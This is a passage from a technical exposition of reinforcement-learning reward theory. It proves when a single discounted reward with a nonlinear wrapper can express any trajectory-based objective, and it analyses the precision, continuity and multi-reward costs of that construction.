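Take two different trajectories, ξ₁ with transitions x₀, x₁, x₂, … and ξ₂ with transitions y₀, y₁, y₂, …, and let s be the first step at which their transitions differ. The rewards before step s cancel, which leaves

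G(ξ₁) − G(ξ₂) = γˢ [ (R(xₛ) − R(yₛ)) + γ(R(xₛ₊₁) − R(yₛ₊₁)) + γ²(R(xₛ₊₂) − R(yₛ₊₂)) + … ].

Inside the square brackets, the first difference is at least m in size. Each later difference is at most M, so even if they all point the other way, together they cannot exceed

γM + γ²M + γ³M + … = γM/(1−γ).

The two returns therefore differ by at least γˢ(m − γM/(1−γ)). If m > γM/(1−γ), this bound is positive, so the return is injective.

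Rearranging the condition gives γ < m/(m+M), so a larger discount is possible when M is small compared with m. But M cannot be too small. If we list |X| different rewards in order, there are |X|−1 gaps between neighbours, each at least m, so M is at least (|X|−1)m. Equal spacing reaches this minimum. With rewards 0, 1, 2, …, |X|−1, the smallest gap is 1 and the largest is |X|−1, and the condition becomes

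γ < 1/|X|.

Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number changes m and M in proportion, so it doesn't help. In the one-state example |X| = 2, so γ must be below 1/2. With γ = 1/3, two runs that first differ at step 0 have returns at least 1/2 apart, and two that first differ at step 1 have returns at least 1/6 apart. These are the gaps in the table.

The discount γ must also be greater than 0. Subramani and colleagues state that any γ below the limit works, but at γ = 0 the return is just the first reward, so all trajectories with the same first transition have the same return. The error doesn't affect the proof, which needs only one suitable γ.

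The lemma covers every infinite sequence of transitions, including those that cannot occur because a transition doesn't start in the state where the previous one ended. It doesn't use the transition probabilities, so a designer who wants an injective return only needs to know how many transitions there are.

### The connection with number bases

The rewards 0, 1, …, |X|−1 act as digits of the return, and multiplying by γ moves a digit one place to the right. The return is written in base 10 if γ = 1/10 and in base 3 if γ = 1/3, where the places after the point stand for thirds, ninths and so on. In the one-state example, the run that plays b, a, b and then a forever has a return of 1.01 in base 3, which is 1 + 1/9.

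Two different decimal expansions can represent the same number, as 0.999… and 1.000… do. This happens in every base, and one of the two expansions always ends by repeating the largest digit forever. The construction avoids this by never using the largest digit. With γ = 1/3, the base is 3 and the construction uses only the digits 0 and 1. More generally, γ = 1/(|X|+1) works because the base is then |X|+1, so its largest digit is |X|, one more than the largest reward.

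At γ = 1/2 the ambiguity returns. The return is now a number in base 2, and a reward of 1 is the largest digit. Playing a once and then b forever gives

0 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1,

and playing b once and then a forever gives 1 + 0 + 0 + … = 1. No wrapper can assign these two runs different values. Subramani and colleagues' inequality is strict for this reason: at γ = 1/2, the later rewards can cancel the first difference exactly.

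In the one-state environment, this collision is harmless. At γ = 1/2, two runs collide only if both contain each action and one ends in an endless string of a's while the other ends in an endless string of b's. Every stationary policy has probability 0 of producing such a run. A policy that gives both actions positive probability keeps playing both with probability 1, and one that always plays the same action never plays the other. The value of h at these returns therefore doesn't affect any stationary policy's score.

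In other environments, the same kind of collision can make two different policies tie. Suppose that action a earns 1 and leads to a room where every later step earns 3, while action b earns 2 and leads to a room where every later step earns 0. At γ = 1/4, the return after action a is 1 + 3(1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2, and the return after action b is also 2. The agent chooses between these runs with its first action, yet every wrapper would give both the same value, whereas a function of trajectories could rank one above the other.

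Larger discounts can also give different runs the same return in the one-state environment. At γ ≈ 0.618, γ + γ² = 1, so playing b, a, a contributes 1 to the return, and so does playing a, b, b. If the two runs then continue identically, their returns are equal. Policy p starts with b, a, a with probability p(1−p)² and with a, b, b with probability p²(1−p), so any policy that randomises has a positive probability of producing each. If a task gives these two openings different values, no wrapper for this reward and discount can match it on every run.

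In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) encounter unique returns in a different problem, training an agent to imitate an expert's attitude to risk over a fixed number of steps without discounting. The agent chooses actions based on the current state, the step number and the total reward so far. They prove that such a policy can always match the expert's distribution of returns exactly, even if the expert's choices depend on the full history.

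For some rewards, however, every trajectory has a different total. The rewards in this setting can depend on the step number, so a designer can put each step's reward in its own decimal place without discounting. The total so far determines the entire history, and a policy that uses the total can be as complicated as one that uses the history directly. With 4 states, 3 actions and 10 steps, Lazzati and Metelli's formula gives 12⁹ possible totals, or over 5 billion. Lazzati and Metelli want policies that a computer can store, so they round the rewards to make many trajectories share a total. Subramani and colleagues want each trajectory to have its own total, because the wrapper can't distinguish trajectories that share one.

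### Closing the circle

Once the return is injective, the rest of the proof is short. Each return x that can occur comes from exactly one trajectory, which we can write as G⁻¹(x). For any function of trajectories f, define

h(x) = f(G⁻¹(x))

on the set of possible returns, and let h be 0 everywhere else. For any trajectory ξ, G⁻¹(G(ξ)) = ξ, so h(G(ξ)) = f(ξ). Taking the average over trajectories gives E[h(G)] = E[f] for every policy. INMR therefore expresses FTR.

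We already know that IMORL (several rewards with an inner wrapper) expresses INMR, and that FTR expresses IMORL. Since INMR also expresses FTR, all three formalisms can express the same policy orderings.

The two-state "exclusive or" environment illustrates the construction with more than two transitions. It has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 transitions, but the four in which the agent stays in the same state never happen. We assign a reward of 0 for playing a in state 1, 1 for b in state 1, 2 for a in state 2 and 3 for b in state 2, and give the impossible transitions the rewards 4 to 7. The discount must be below 1/8, so we can use 0.1 and write the returns as decimals.

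The policy ab, which plays a in state 1 and b in state 2, has a return of 0.3030… if it starts in state 1 and 3.0303… if it starts in state 2. The policy ba has a return of 1.2121… or 2.1212…. For aa the returns are 0.2020… and 2.0202…, and for bb they are 1.3131… and 3.1313…. An even digit always means action a and an odd digit always means action b. So let h be 1 if one of the first two digits is even and the other is odd, and 0 otherwise. Then ab and ba score 1, and aa and bb score 0. (The earlier absolute-value wrapper needed only simpler rewards, but it was specific to this task.)

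The circle also means that one reward can replace several. For example, the designer of the delivery robot that serves two districts values each run by the smaller of the two districts' returns. She can instead give the robot a single reward with an injective return. The new wrapper decodes that return into a trajectory, computes each district's return, and takes the smaller. This doesn't conflict with Skalse and Abate's theorem about linear weightings, because the theorem doesn't allow a wrapper around the single reward.

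This example also shows that the new discount needn't reflect how much the designer cares about the future. If the original returns used a discount of 0.9, the wrapper can still recalculate them with 0.9, even if the new reward has a discount of 1/3 or less. In the one-state environment, the run that alternates between b and a has a return of 9/8 under the new reward. At a discount of 0.9, its original returns were about 5.26 for b and 4.74 for a, so h(9/8) is about 4.74. The small discount keeps the digits of the return separate, and the wrapper can give a late step as much importance as an early one.

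### Does the average of the wrapper exist?

A function has an average only if it is "measurable", a condition that excludes functions too irregular for probability theory to handle. Subramani and colleagues define lotteries over trajectories using finite segments, partly to avoid problems with non-measurable sets, but when they prove the equivalence, they don't check whether h is measurable.

The average of h(G(ξ)) over trajectories exists exactly when the average of f(ξ) does, because the two are the same function of the trajectory. Computing that average from the distribution of returns also requires h to be measurable as a function of real numbers. The following derivation, which is not in the paper, shows that h is measurable whenever f is.

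1. G is continuous. If two trajectories agree for the first T steps, their returns differ by at most γᵀM/(1−γ), which shrinks to 0 as T grows.
2. The space of trajectories is compact, which means that every infinite list of trajectories has a sublist that converges to some trajectory. There are finitely many transitions, so infinitely many trajectories in the list share a first transition. Infinitely many of those share a second transition, and so on.
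3. By a standard theorem, an injective continuous function from a compact space to the real numbers has a continuous inverse. G⁻¹ is therefore continuous on the set of possible returns.
4. The set of possible returns is closed, again because the space of trajectories is compact. So h combines a measurable function with a continuous one on a closed set, and is 0 elsewhere, which makes it measurable.

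The third step also follows directly from the lemma. At γ = 1/3, two runs that first differ at step s have returns at least (1/2)(1/3)ˢ apart. If their returns are closer than that, the runs must agree through step s. Runs with nearly equal returns therefore start with the same long sequence of actions.

The first version of Subramani and colleagues' paper said that G⁻¹ will in general be an "extremely bizarre function", but they later dropped the remark. The function is well behaved, but its domain is strange. In the one-state example, the possible returns lie between 0 and 3/2. The first action rules out the middle third of this range, the second rules out the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. The result is an enlarged copy of the Cantor set, which contains infinitely many points but has a total length of 0. After ten actions, 1,024 intervals remain, with a combined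 length of about 0.026.

Because the inverse is continuous, any jumps in h come from the task. For "the first two actions differ", we can make h continuous on the whole number line by letting it rise from 0 to 1 between 1/6 and 1/3, and fall back to 0 between 7/6 and 4/3. No return lies inside either gap, so the task is unchanged. For "never leave", however, h has a jump at 0. Suppose staying has a reward of 0, leaving has a reward of 1, every later step has a reward of 2, and γ = 0.1. A run that never leaves has a return of 0, and one that leaves after four steps has a return of 0.0001222…. The later the agent leaves, the closer its return is to 0, but h has to be 1 at 0 and 0 at the return of every run that leaves. This jump comes from the task, because a run that leaves after a million steps still fails completely.

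### Agreement on every trajectory

The construction proves more than the definition of expressive power requires. Two objectives can rank all policies the same way and still assign different values to individual trajectories. In the one-state environment, let a new objective give 2 to runs that start with a and then b, and 0 to all other runs. Policy p then has an expected value of 2p(1−p), as it does under "the first two actions differ". But on every run in which the first two actions differ, the new objective gives 2 or 0, while the old one gives 1.

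The new wrapper and reward, by contrast, give the same value as f on every run. They therefore preserve the ranking of policies, the size of the difference between any two policies' values, and the full distribution of f's value across runs, including its variance and the probability that it falls below some threshold.

The equality h(G(ξ)) = f(ξ) still holds on every trajectory if the transition probabilities or the starting distribution change, as long as the states and actions stay the same. The designer can therefore keep the same reward, discount and wrapper, although the definition doesn't require this. If she changes the task instead, she has to replace the wrapper but can keep the reward and discount. This is because the reward only records what happened, while the wrapper contains all the information about which trajectories she prefers.

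That record has to be exact, and even an environment with 400 transitions needs a discount below 1/400. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that the proof relies on infinite precision and arbitrarily complex functions. They add that in many practical situations it would be reasonable to regard FTR as strictly more expressive than IMORL, and IMORL as strictly more expressive than INMR.

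## What does the reduction cost in precision and complexity?

Subramani and colleagues doubt that stricter definitions would free the equivalence from its tiny discounts, infinite precision and arbitrarily complex wrappers, because someone can game almost any formal definition of an informal idea. They suggest repeating the comparison under restrictions that a real computer or designer would face, and they offer a list that they call highly incomplete:

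- a cutoff on the precision of the returns that a wrapper takes as input, perhaps the precision with which computers store real numbers
- a condition on the wrapper itself, for example that it be continuous, differentiable, monotonic, analytic or computable
- a cap on the number of rewards in the multi-objective formalisms, set below the number of transitions.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published this comparison for INMR, IMORL and FTR, though some recent work comes close. *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez Aguilar and López-Sánchez, examines which functions for combining several rewards have an optimal policy and which preferences such functions can express. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows that any reward for a whole trajectory splits into rewards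 for single steps, provided that the learner's internal representation distinguishes every opening segment. The representation, rather than the return, then has to distinguish histories. Abel and Ho treat expressive power as only one question about a reward, and observe that much of the history of rewards has been about what they make easy to compute.

Subramani and colleagues put no figures on the costs of their construction, but we can work many of them out from the lemma.

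### How many steps fit in one number?

A grid of 25 squares with 4 actions has 25 × 4 × 25 = 2,500 transitions, so the lemma requires a discount below 1/2,500, or 0.0004. Delaying a reward by one step therefore shrinks its contribution to the return by a factor of more than 2,500. Since 2,500 is about 2^11.3, each further step requires over 11 more bits of precision.

A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, enough to distinguish about 9.0 × 10¹⁵ evenly spaced values. It can therefore encode any sequence of four transitions, of which there are about 3.9 × 10¹³, but not every sequence of five, of which there are about 9.8 × 10¹⁶.

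Storing a return as a 64-bit floating-point number can lose information about later rewards. Suppose the rewards are the integers from 0 to 2,499, γ = 0.0003, and the first transition has a reward of 2,400. Neighbouring floating-point numbers of that size are about 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ apart. The fifth transition adds at most 2.0 × 10⁻¹¹ to the return, so rounding merges its 2,500 possible rewards into about 45 groups. The sixth adds at most 6 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is too little to change the stored number.

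How much this matters depends on the task. Checking whether the first two actions differ takes only two steps. But if the designer wants the wrapper to recover an ordinary return with a discount of 0.99, the first four steps carry only about 4% of the total weight, so the return can still vary over about 96% of its range.

The lemma is stricter than necessary here because it covers sequences of transitions that cannot occur. If two runs first differ at step s, they made the same transition just before it, so they are in the same state at step s. (At step 0, this requires a known starting state.) Therefore, only transitions that leave the same state need different rewards. Each square in the grid has 4 × 25 = 100 such transitions, so the designer can reuse the rewards 0 to 99 in every square. The same proof then works with a first difference of at least 1 and later differences of at most 99,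 and the discount only has to be below 1/100.

She can do better still if the transitions are deterministic, because the starting state and the actions then determine the rest of the trajectory. She only has to encode the sequence of moves in the return, which she can do by giving the four moves rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and using a discount below 1/4.

| What the return identifies at each step | Possibilities | Discount must be below | Binary digits per step | Steps in 53 digits |
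|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any transition | 2,500 | 0.0004 | 11.3 | 4 |
| Action and next state, given the current state | 100 | 0.01 | 6.6 | 7 |
| Action only | 4 | 0.25 | 2 | 26 |

The 26 in the last row is an upper limit, because 4²⁶ = 2⁵², which just fits. If the run continues forever, later rewards also take up room, so the discount has to be somewhat below 1/4 to leave gaps between the codes. Choosing the discount that maximizes the smallest gap gives about 23 steps.

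More digits would solve the problem for any fixed number of steps. Software can store numbers of any length, and at 11.3 binary digits a step, a run of 1,000 transitions needs about 1.4 kilobytes, the same as a plain list of the transitions. The code therefore stores a history efficiently, but a "return" of 11,300 binary digits is a log of the run written as a number. Subramani and colleagues' remark that FTR is stronger than INMR in practice makes sense if we expect a return to be a number of ordinary size. IMORL then falls between the two, because a second return would add a second number and so double the space available.

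Some codes are less efficient than this one. Lazzati and Metelli give an example of a reward with a different total for every run, which uses a separate decimal place for each combination of step, state and action. With 4 states, 3 actions and 10 steps, that takes 120 decimal places. Since there are 12 possibilities at each step, 11 would be enough.

### What rounding does to "never leave"

No fixed number of digits is enough for tasks that depend on the entire infinite run. With the code used earlier for "never leave", a run that never leaves the start state has a return of 0, and a run that leaves at step t has a return of about 1.2 × 10⁻ᵗ. Floating-point numbers are unusually well suited to representing such small values, but a 64-bit number can distinguish the return from 0 only for t up to 323. If a run leaves later than that, its return rounds to 0 and the run counts as a success.

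A policy that leaves with probability 0.001 at each step has about a 72% chance of getting through the first 324 steps without leaving, so it now scores about 0.72. A policy that leaves with probability 0.01 scores about 0.04. Both should tie at 0, along with every other policy that ever leaves.

A different code or a longer number would not help. If the wrapper depends on only a fixed number of initial steps, a policy's value is a polynomial in its action probabilities and is therefore continuous. Limiting precision thus makes this ordering impossible to express, although the fair-coin ranking can still be expressed because it needs only two steps.

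### Could cleverer rewards allow a larger discount?

The limit of 1/|X| came from an inequality that is sufficient for an injective return. If every sequence of transitions is possible, as in an environment with one state, no reward gives an injective return at any γ ≥ 1/|X|, even if its values are unequal or irrational.

To prove this, write N for |X| and K for the set of all possible returns.

1. The first transition divides K into N pieces. If that transition is x, the return is R(x) plus γ times the return of the rest of the run, and the rest can be any sequence. Each piece is therefore a copy of K, shrunk by the factor γ and shifted by R(x).
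2. Suppose that the return is injective. Then no two pieces share a point. As we saw earlier, K is closed and bounded, so there is a positive distance between any two pieces.
3. Let L(ε) be the total length of the set of points that lie within ε of K. The points within γε of K form N shrunken copies of this set, each of length γL(ε). If ε is small enough, the copies don't overlap, and so L(γε) = NγL(ε).
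4. If γ ≥ 1/N, then Nγ is at least 1, and L(γε) is at least L(ε). But every point within γε of K is also within ε of K, and the wider neighbourhood sticks out further beyond the largest return, by (1−γ)ε. L(γε) must therefore be strictly less than L(ε), which is a contradiction.

The neighbourhoods are necessary because K itself may have a total length of 0, like the Cantor set in the one-state example, and comparing 0 with Nγ × 0 would be uninformative.

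So 1/|X| is the exact limit for environments of this kind. With two actions, every discount of 1/2 or more produces a collision, whatever the rewards are. The earlier examples were at 1/2 and 0.618.

The proof also adapts to environments with several states. Suppose every action in the grid can lead to every square, and consider the total length of the neighbourhoods for the 25 possible starting squares. When ε shrinks to γε, this total is multiplied by 100γ. An injective return therefore needs a discount below 1/100, the same limit we reached by reusing rewards. When fewer transitions are possible, the limit is higher.

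If the discount must stay at 0.99, the return cannot be injective when some reachable state has two actions that lead straight back to it. A designer can still express her task if it gives the same value to all runs that share a return.

### How complicated is the wrapper?

Suppose a task classifies each run as a success or a failure based on its first 20 actions, each chosen from 4 options. There are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹², possible sequences. If the task follows no pattern, the designer needs a table with one entry for each sequence, which takes up 137 gigabytes at one bit per entry.

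Better notation would rarely shorten the table much. Each way of filling it in defines a different task, and there are far fewer short descriptions than long ones, so fewer than one task in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than its table.

A function f of the whole trajectory needs the same table as the wrapper h, so the table's size is not due to the reduction. The only difference is that h looks up the entries by return instead of by history. If we object to INMR because h may need a trillion entries, we have to object to FTR for the same reason.

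The reduction does add complexity when f is simple but decoding the return makes h complicated. Take the one-state environment with γ = 1/3, and let a run succeed if its first 20 actions include an even number of b's. An observer can check this by remembering only whether the count so far is even or odd. But h has to work from the return, which falls into one of 2²⁰ (about a million) intervals, one for each possible sequence of the first 20 actions. As the return increases, h switches between 0 and 1 about 700,000 times.

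Whether that makes h complicated depends on how the designer writes it down. A graph or a table of switching points would be unmanageable, but a program needs only a short loop that decodes one action at a time and updates the count. More generally, if a program can compute f to any desired accuracy from a long enough opening of the run, it can also compute h by first decoding the return. Because there are gaps between the codes, a sufficiently precise approximation of the return identifies the opening. So requiring wrappers to be computable in this sense doesn't break the equivalence, as long as f must be computable too.

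Even an ordinary return becomes expensive once the designer has to decode it. In the one-state environment, let f be the return for action b at a discount of 0.99, which ranges from 0 to 100. Suppose that she wants to recover it from the code with γ = 1/3. After she has decoded n actions, the remaining ones can still change f by up to 0.99ⁿ of its range. To narrow f down to an interval as wide as 1% of the range, she needs

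0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.01, and therefore n ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.99 ≈ 458.2.

So she has to decode 459 actions. Each action divides the scale of the code by 3, so the code needs 459 × log₁₀ 3 ≈ 219 decimal places. A 64-bit number holds only about 33 actions at this discount, which leaves 72% of the range undetermined. A code with γ just below 1/2 would still need at least 138 decimal places.

If she had set the discount to 0.99, f would be the return itself, and two decimal digits would give the same accuracy. Nobody would use the code for this particular task, but a designer who relies on one universal code and changes only the wrapper between tasks needs the extra precision whenever late steps matter about as much as early ones.

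### Continuous wrappers

Of the conditions that Subramani and colleagues list, continuity is the easiest to check. A function f is continuous if any two runs that agree for long enough have nearly the same value. Every discounted return is continuous, and so is "the first two actions differ", but "never leave" isn't. If f must be continuous in FTR, and h must be continuous in INMR and IMORL, the three formalisms are still equally expressive.

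IMORL still expresses INMR, and FTR still expresses IMORL, because applying a continuous h to continuous returns gives a continuous f. INMR also still expresses FTR, using an injective return G as before. The inverse G⁻¹ is continuous on the set of possible returns, so h(x) = f(G⁻¹(x)) is continuous there too.

It remains to define h on the rest of the number line without creating a jump. The possible returns form a closed set, so the rest of the line consists of gaps. Across each gap between two returns, let h follow the straight line that joins its values at the two ends. Beyond the smallest and largest returns, let it be constant. The result is continuous everywhere. (This is a simple case of a standard result, the Tietze extension theorem.)

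All three formalisms lose some orderings under this restriction. If f is continuous, we can approximate it as closely as we like by a function of the first T steps, whose average is a polynomial in the action probabilities. A policy's value therefore changes continuously with the policy, and none of the three can express "never leave". All three can still express the fair-coin ranking, so they remain strictly more expressive than Markov rewards.

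### Steep and smooth wrappers

A continuous wrapper can still be extremely steep. A function is Lipschitz if there is some limit on its steepness, meaning a constant C such that changing the input by an amount d never changes the output by more than Cd. The wrapper that recovers the return for b at a discount of 0.99 is continuous but not Lipschitz. Take two runs that differ only at step s. Their codes differ by (1/3)ˢ, while the values of f differ by 0.99ˢ. The ratio is

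0.99ˢ / (1/3)ˢ = 2.97ˢ,

which is about 53,000 at s = 10 and grows without limit.

The same calculation rules out smooth wrappers for this code. For any run, changing a single action at later and later steps makes the ratio grow, so h has no finite slope at any possible return. Any other injective code has the same problem, because its discount must be below 1/2, and 0.99 divided by any such discount is greater than 1. The problem comes from the code, since the ordinary return at a discount of 0.99 is a very smooth objective.

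A Lipschitz wrapper h does exist when f discounts the future at least as heavily as the code. For example, if f is the return for b at a discount of 0.3 and the code uses 1/3, the difference in f between two trajectories is never more than 3 times the difference in their coded returns. A Lipschitz wrapper also exists when f depends only on a fixed number of initial steps, because h can be constant on each interval of returns and change smoothly in the gaps, as it did for "the first two actions differ".

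This gives a smooth approximation to any continuous f. If n is large enough, runs with the same first n actions have values of f within 0.01 of each other, and h can be constant on each of the resulting intervals. Every policy's value is then correct to within 0.01, and any two policies whose true values differ by more than 0.02 keep their order. However, policies that should tie may get different values, which changes the ordering. The wrapper h is also very steep. For the return with discount factor 0.99, a tolerance of 1% of the range requires 459 actions, and the slope must exceed 10²¹⁶ somewhere.

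Analytic wrappers are more limited still, and cannot reproduce even the simple task "the first two actions differ" through an injective return. A function is analytic if, near every point, it equals a power series, as polynomials and exponentials do. If an analytic function is constant on infinitely many points that crowd together around some point, it is constant everywhere. The task gives 1 to every run that starts with a and then b. These runs have infinitely many distinct returns, which crowd together because runs that agree for a long time have nearly equal returns. An analytic wrapper h would therefore have to be 1 everywhere, but the task gives 0 to runs that start with two a's.

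It can still express the *ordering*. Let action b have a reward of 1 and action a a reward of −1, choose any γ between 0 and 1, and let h(G) = −G². For policy p, the average return is (2p−1)/(1−γ), and its variance is (1−(2p−1)²)/(1−γ²). The average of G² is the square of the mean plus the variance, which gives

E[h(G)] = −1/(1−γ²) − (2p−1)² × 2γ / ((1−γ)²(1+γ)).

Only the factor (2p−1)² depends on the policy, and it grows as p moves away from 1/2. The fair coin therefore ranks first, and the other policies rank by how close they are to it. At γ = 0.9, the fair coin scores about −5.3, and "always a" and "always b" both score −100. This objective does not require recovering the order of the actions, so a parabola works as the wrapper, the discount can be an ordinary one, and the return needs very little precision.

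Limits on smoothness therefore break the construction, but they don't show that the formalisms differ in expressive power. Showing that would require an ordering that no permitted combination of reward, discount and wrapper can produce, including combinations that assign quite different values to individual runs. Such orderings are easier to find if the wrapper must be monotonic, because a run with a higher return can then never score worse than one with a lower return.

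## Do several rewards say more than one once limits apply?

If the designer may use any wrapper and any discount, extra rewards add nothing, because a single return can already encode the whole trajectory. Subramani and colleagues suggest limiting the wrapper or the number of rewards, but they don't work out the consequences. In the one-state environment, the answer depends on the limit. With monotonic wrappers, two rewards express more policy orderings than one does. With a fixed discount, several rewards can distinguish trajectories that a single reward cannot, but the single reward often still gives the same ranking of policies.

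### Wrappers that never penalise a higher return

An increasing wrapper may have flat stretches, but it never lowers a run's score for earning more reward. This requirement is natural because a designer who calls something a reward presumably wants more of it. The square root is increasing, but min(x, 10 − x), which recovered the smaller of two returns from one of them, is not, because it falls once x passes 5.

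With one reward and an increasing wrapper, the fair coin cannot be the only best policy:

1. Suppose that the reward for b is at least as high as the reward for a.
2. At each step, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and play b if it is below p and a otherwise. This produces runs of policy p.
3. Now raise p but keep the same random numbers. Some a's become b's, and no b becomes an a. No reward goes down, so the return doesn't either.
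4. Since h is increasing, no run's score goes down, and neither does the average E[h(G)].

The value therefore never falls as p rises from 0 to 1, or never rises if a has the higher reward. But the fair coin can beat both "always a" and "always b" only if the value rises and then falls. A decreasing wrapper reverses the direction in each case, so the value still can't do both.

Two rewards are enough to express the fair-coin ranking. Let one reward give 1 for a and the other give 1 for b, and call their returns G_a and G_b. Let h = min(G_a, G_b), which is weakly increasing in both returns.

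Suppose that γ is between 0 and 1/2. If the first action is a, then G_a is at least 1, while G_b is at most γ + γ² + … = γ/(1−γ), which is less than 1. The smaller return is therefore G_b. Each later action is b with probability p, so G_b averages pγ/(1−γ) in this case. If the first action is b, the same argument gives an average of (1−p)γ/(1−γ). Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

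E[h(G_a, G_b)] = (1−p) × pγ/(1−γ) + p × (1−p)γ/(1−γ) = 2p(1−p)γ/(1−γ).

This equals a positive constant times the probability that the first two actions differ. At γ = 1/3 the constant is 1/2, so the fair coin scores 1/4.

The "exclusive or" task also shows that, with an increasing wrapper, two rewards can express an ordering that one cannot. If b earns no more than a in state 2, switching from a to b never raises the return of any run, so ab cannot beat aa. Ranking ab above aa therefore requires R(2, b) > R(2, a). By the same argument, ranking ba above bb requires R(2, a) > R(2, b), and a single reward cannot satisfy both. The absolute-value wrapper avoided this conflict earlier because it falls and then rises. If a second reward is the negative of the first, the designer can replace |G| with the larger of G and −G, which is increasing in both returns.

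A single reward with an increasing wrapper is still more expressive than a plain Markov reward. The wrapper for "never leave" is increasing, and so is the cautious wrapper G − G²/8 over the range of returns where we used it.

### A reward and its reverse

In both examples, the second reward adds no information about the run. The returns G_a and G_b always add up to 1/(1−γ), so either one determines the other, and −G follows from G. The second reward helps because it lets the score go down as G goes up, while the wrapper still counts as increasing.

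The same trick works for any bounded function of trajectories. Take a reward R with an injective return G, and let the second reward be −R. Suppose that g is the wrapper the designer would have used with one reward, and that its values lie between L and U. For a pair of returns (x, y), define

- h(x, y) = g(x) if x + y = 0
- h(x, y) = U if x + y > 0
- h(x, y) = L if x + y < 0.

Every real run has returns G and −G, which sum to 0, so it scores g(G), as before. The wrapper is increasing because raising x or y raises x + y, which can move the score from L to g or U, or from g to U, but never down.

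So two rewards with an increasing wrapper can reproduce every bounded function of trajectories, and a third reward adds nothing for these tasks. Banning negative rewards would not prevent this, because the designer could make the reversed reward nonnegative by adding a constant.

This result gives several rewards a real advantage over one, but they gain it rather easily, because they can conflict with each other. Speed and safety often conflict, so a designer with two such goals could satisfy the monotonicity requirement without any tricks.

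### What several rewards can detect at a fixed discount

Now let the designer use any wrapper but require her to keep a particular discount. For a single run ξ, let n(x) be the discounted number of times the run makes transition x:

n(x) = the sum of γᵗ over the steps t at which the transition is x.

The occupancy measure is the average of these counts over runs. If R_i is one of the designer's rewards, its return is

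G_i(ξ) = Σ R_i(x) n(x),

where the sum runs over transitions. Every return with this discount is therefore a linear function of the same counts. Two runs with equal counts have equal returns under every reward, so IMORL must give them the same score, however many rewards it uses. At the other extreme, |X| rewards that each count one transition give the wrapper all the information in the counts.

With one state and two actions, the counts add up to 1/(1−γ), so the count for b determines the count for a. At any fixed discount, extra rewards therefore add nothing to what one reward provides.

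With four actions, there are three independent counts, and one reward combines them into a single number. Its return can be injective only if γ is below 1/4. Two rewards can identify every action for any positive γ below 1/2. The actions can be labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11, with the first reward equal to the first digit and the second reward equal to the second. Each return then determines its own sequence of digits, and the two sequences together give the actions. For the grid with 2,500 transitions, labels of twelve binary digits are enough, so twelve rewards raise the lemma's limit from 1/2,500 to 1/2.

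In an environment with one state, more rewards cannot raise the limit on γ above 1/2, because some runs use only two of the four actions. For those runs the counts again reduce to a single number, and we know that some of them collide whenever γ ≥ 1/2. For example, at γ ≈ 0.618 the openings b, a, a and a, b, b both add 1 to the count for a and 1 to the count for b. At an ordinary discount such as 0.99, no collection of rewards can identify every run. Adapting the earlier proof from lengths to volumes gives a weaker bound. With four actions, the set of possible count vectors consists of four copies of itself, each shrunk by a factor of γ in three dimensions, so telling every run apart requires 4γ³ < 1, or γ below about 0.63.

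### The ranking can survive a collision

When two runs collide, the proof that INMR expresses FTR fails at that discount. INMR may still express the policy ordering, because it only has to rank the policies correctly, not give every run the same score the task gives it.

In the one-state environment with two actions, we have already seen the wrapper −G² express the fair-coin ranking with a single reward at every γ between 0 and 1. If a earns 0 and b earns 1, the same parabola becomes, up to a positive factor and a constant,

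h(G) = G × (1/(1−γ) − G).

The first factor is the discounted count of b and the second is the discounted count of a. Their product has a term γˢ⁺ᵗ for every pair of steps s and t where the agent plays b at step s and a at step t. The agent can't play both at the same step, so s and t must differ, and each such pair occurs with probability p(1−p). The average score is therefore a positive multiple of p(1−p).

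On individual runs, this wrapper, h, can score a failure at the task "the first two actions differ" above a success. At γ = 0.9, a run that plays a once and then b forever succeeds and scores 1 × 9 = 9. A run that plays a twice and then b forever fails but scores 1.9 × 8.1 = 15.39. These errors do not affect the ranking of stationary policies.

The parabola is one case of a more general result. Expanding Gʲ gives products of rewards from j steps, some of which may coincide. A product is 1 only if the agent plays b at all of those steps, which has probability pʲ if the steps are all different and a lower power of p if some coincide. So E[Gʲ] is a polynomial in p of degree exactly j, and the designer can build any polynomial in p by combining E[G], E[G²] and so on. If a task depends on a fixed number of steps, its value is a polynomial in p, so one reward with a polynomial wrapper can express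 its ranking at every discount between 0 and 1. For instance, "exactly one of the first three actions is b" has value 3p(1−p)², which is highest at p = 1/3, and a cubic wrapper reproduces it even at γ = 0.99.

With three actions and polynomial wrappers, two rewards have an advantage over one. Let the third action be "wait", and suppose the task is to play a and b in either order in the first two steps. If the agent plays a with probability p_a and b with probability p_b, the task's value is 2p_a p_b. By the same calculation as before, two rewards, one counting a and the other counting b, can express this ranking at every discount between 0 and 1 if the wrapper multiplies their returns.

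One reward with a polynomial wrapper cannot express this ordering. Policies that never play a mix only b and "wait", and they all have value 0, so they must tie. If b and "wait" had different rewards, the average score of these policies would be a polynomial in p_b of the same degree as the wrapper. It could be constant only if the wrapper were constant, which would make all policies tie. So b and "wait" must have the same reward, and by the same argument, so must a and "wait". All three actions then have the same reward, so all policies tie, which this ordering does not allow.

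One reward with an arbitrary wrapper can express this ranking when γ is below 1/3, because the reward can then give every trajectory a different return. It is not known whether any wrapper would work at γ = 0.9, or whether INMR, IMORL and FTR can in general express the same orderings when they must share an ordinary discount. Subramani and colleagues' theorem doesn't answer the second question, because their definition lets the discount vary.

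### Minimum standards for several averages

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) extends the work of Abel and colleagues on sets of acceptable policies from one reward to several. The designer lists finitely many acceptable and unacceptable policies, then chooses some number of rewards and sets a minimum expected return for each. A policy passes if it meets every minimum. Unlike an inner wrapper, these minimums apply after averaging over trajectories.

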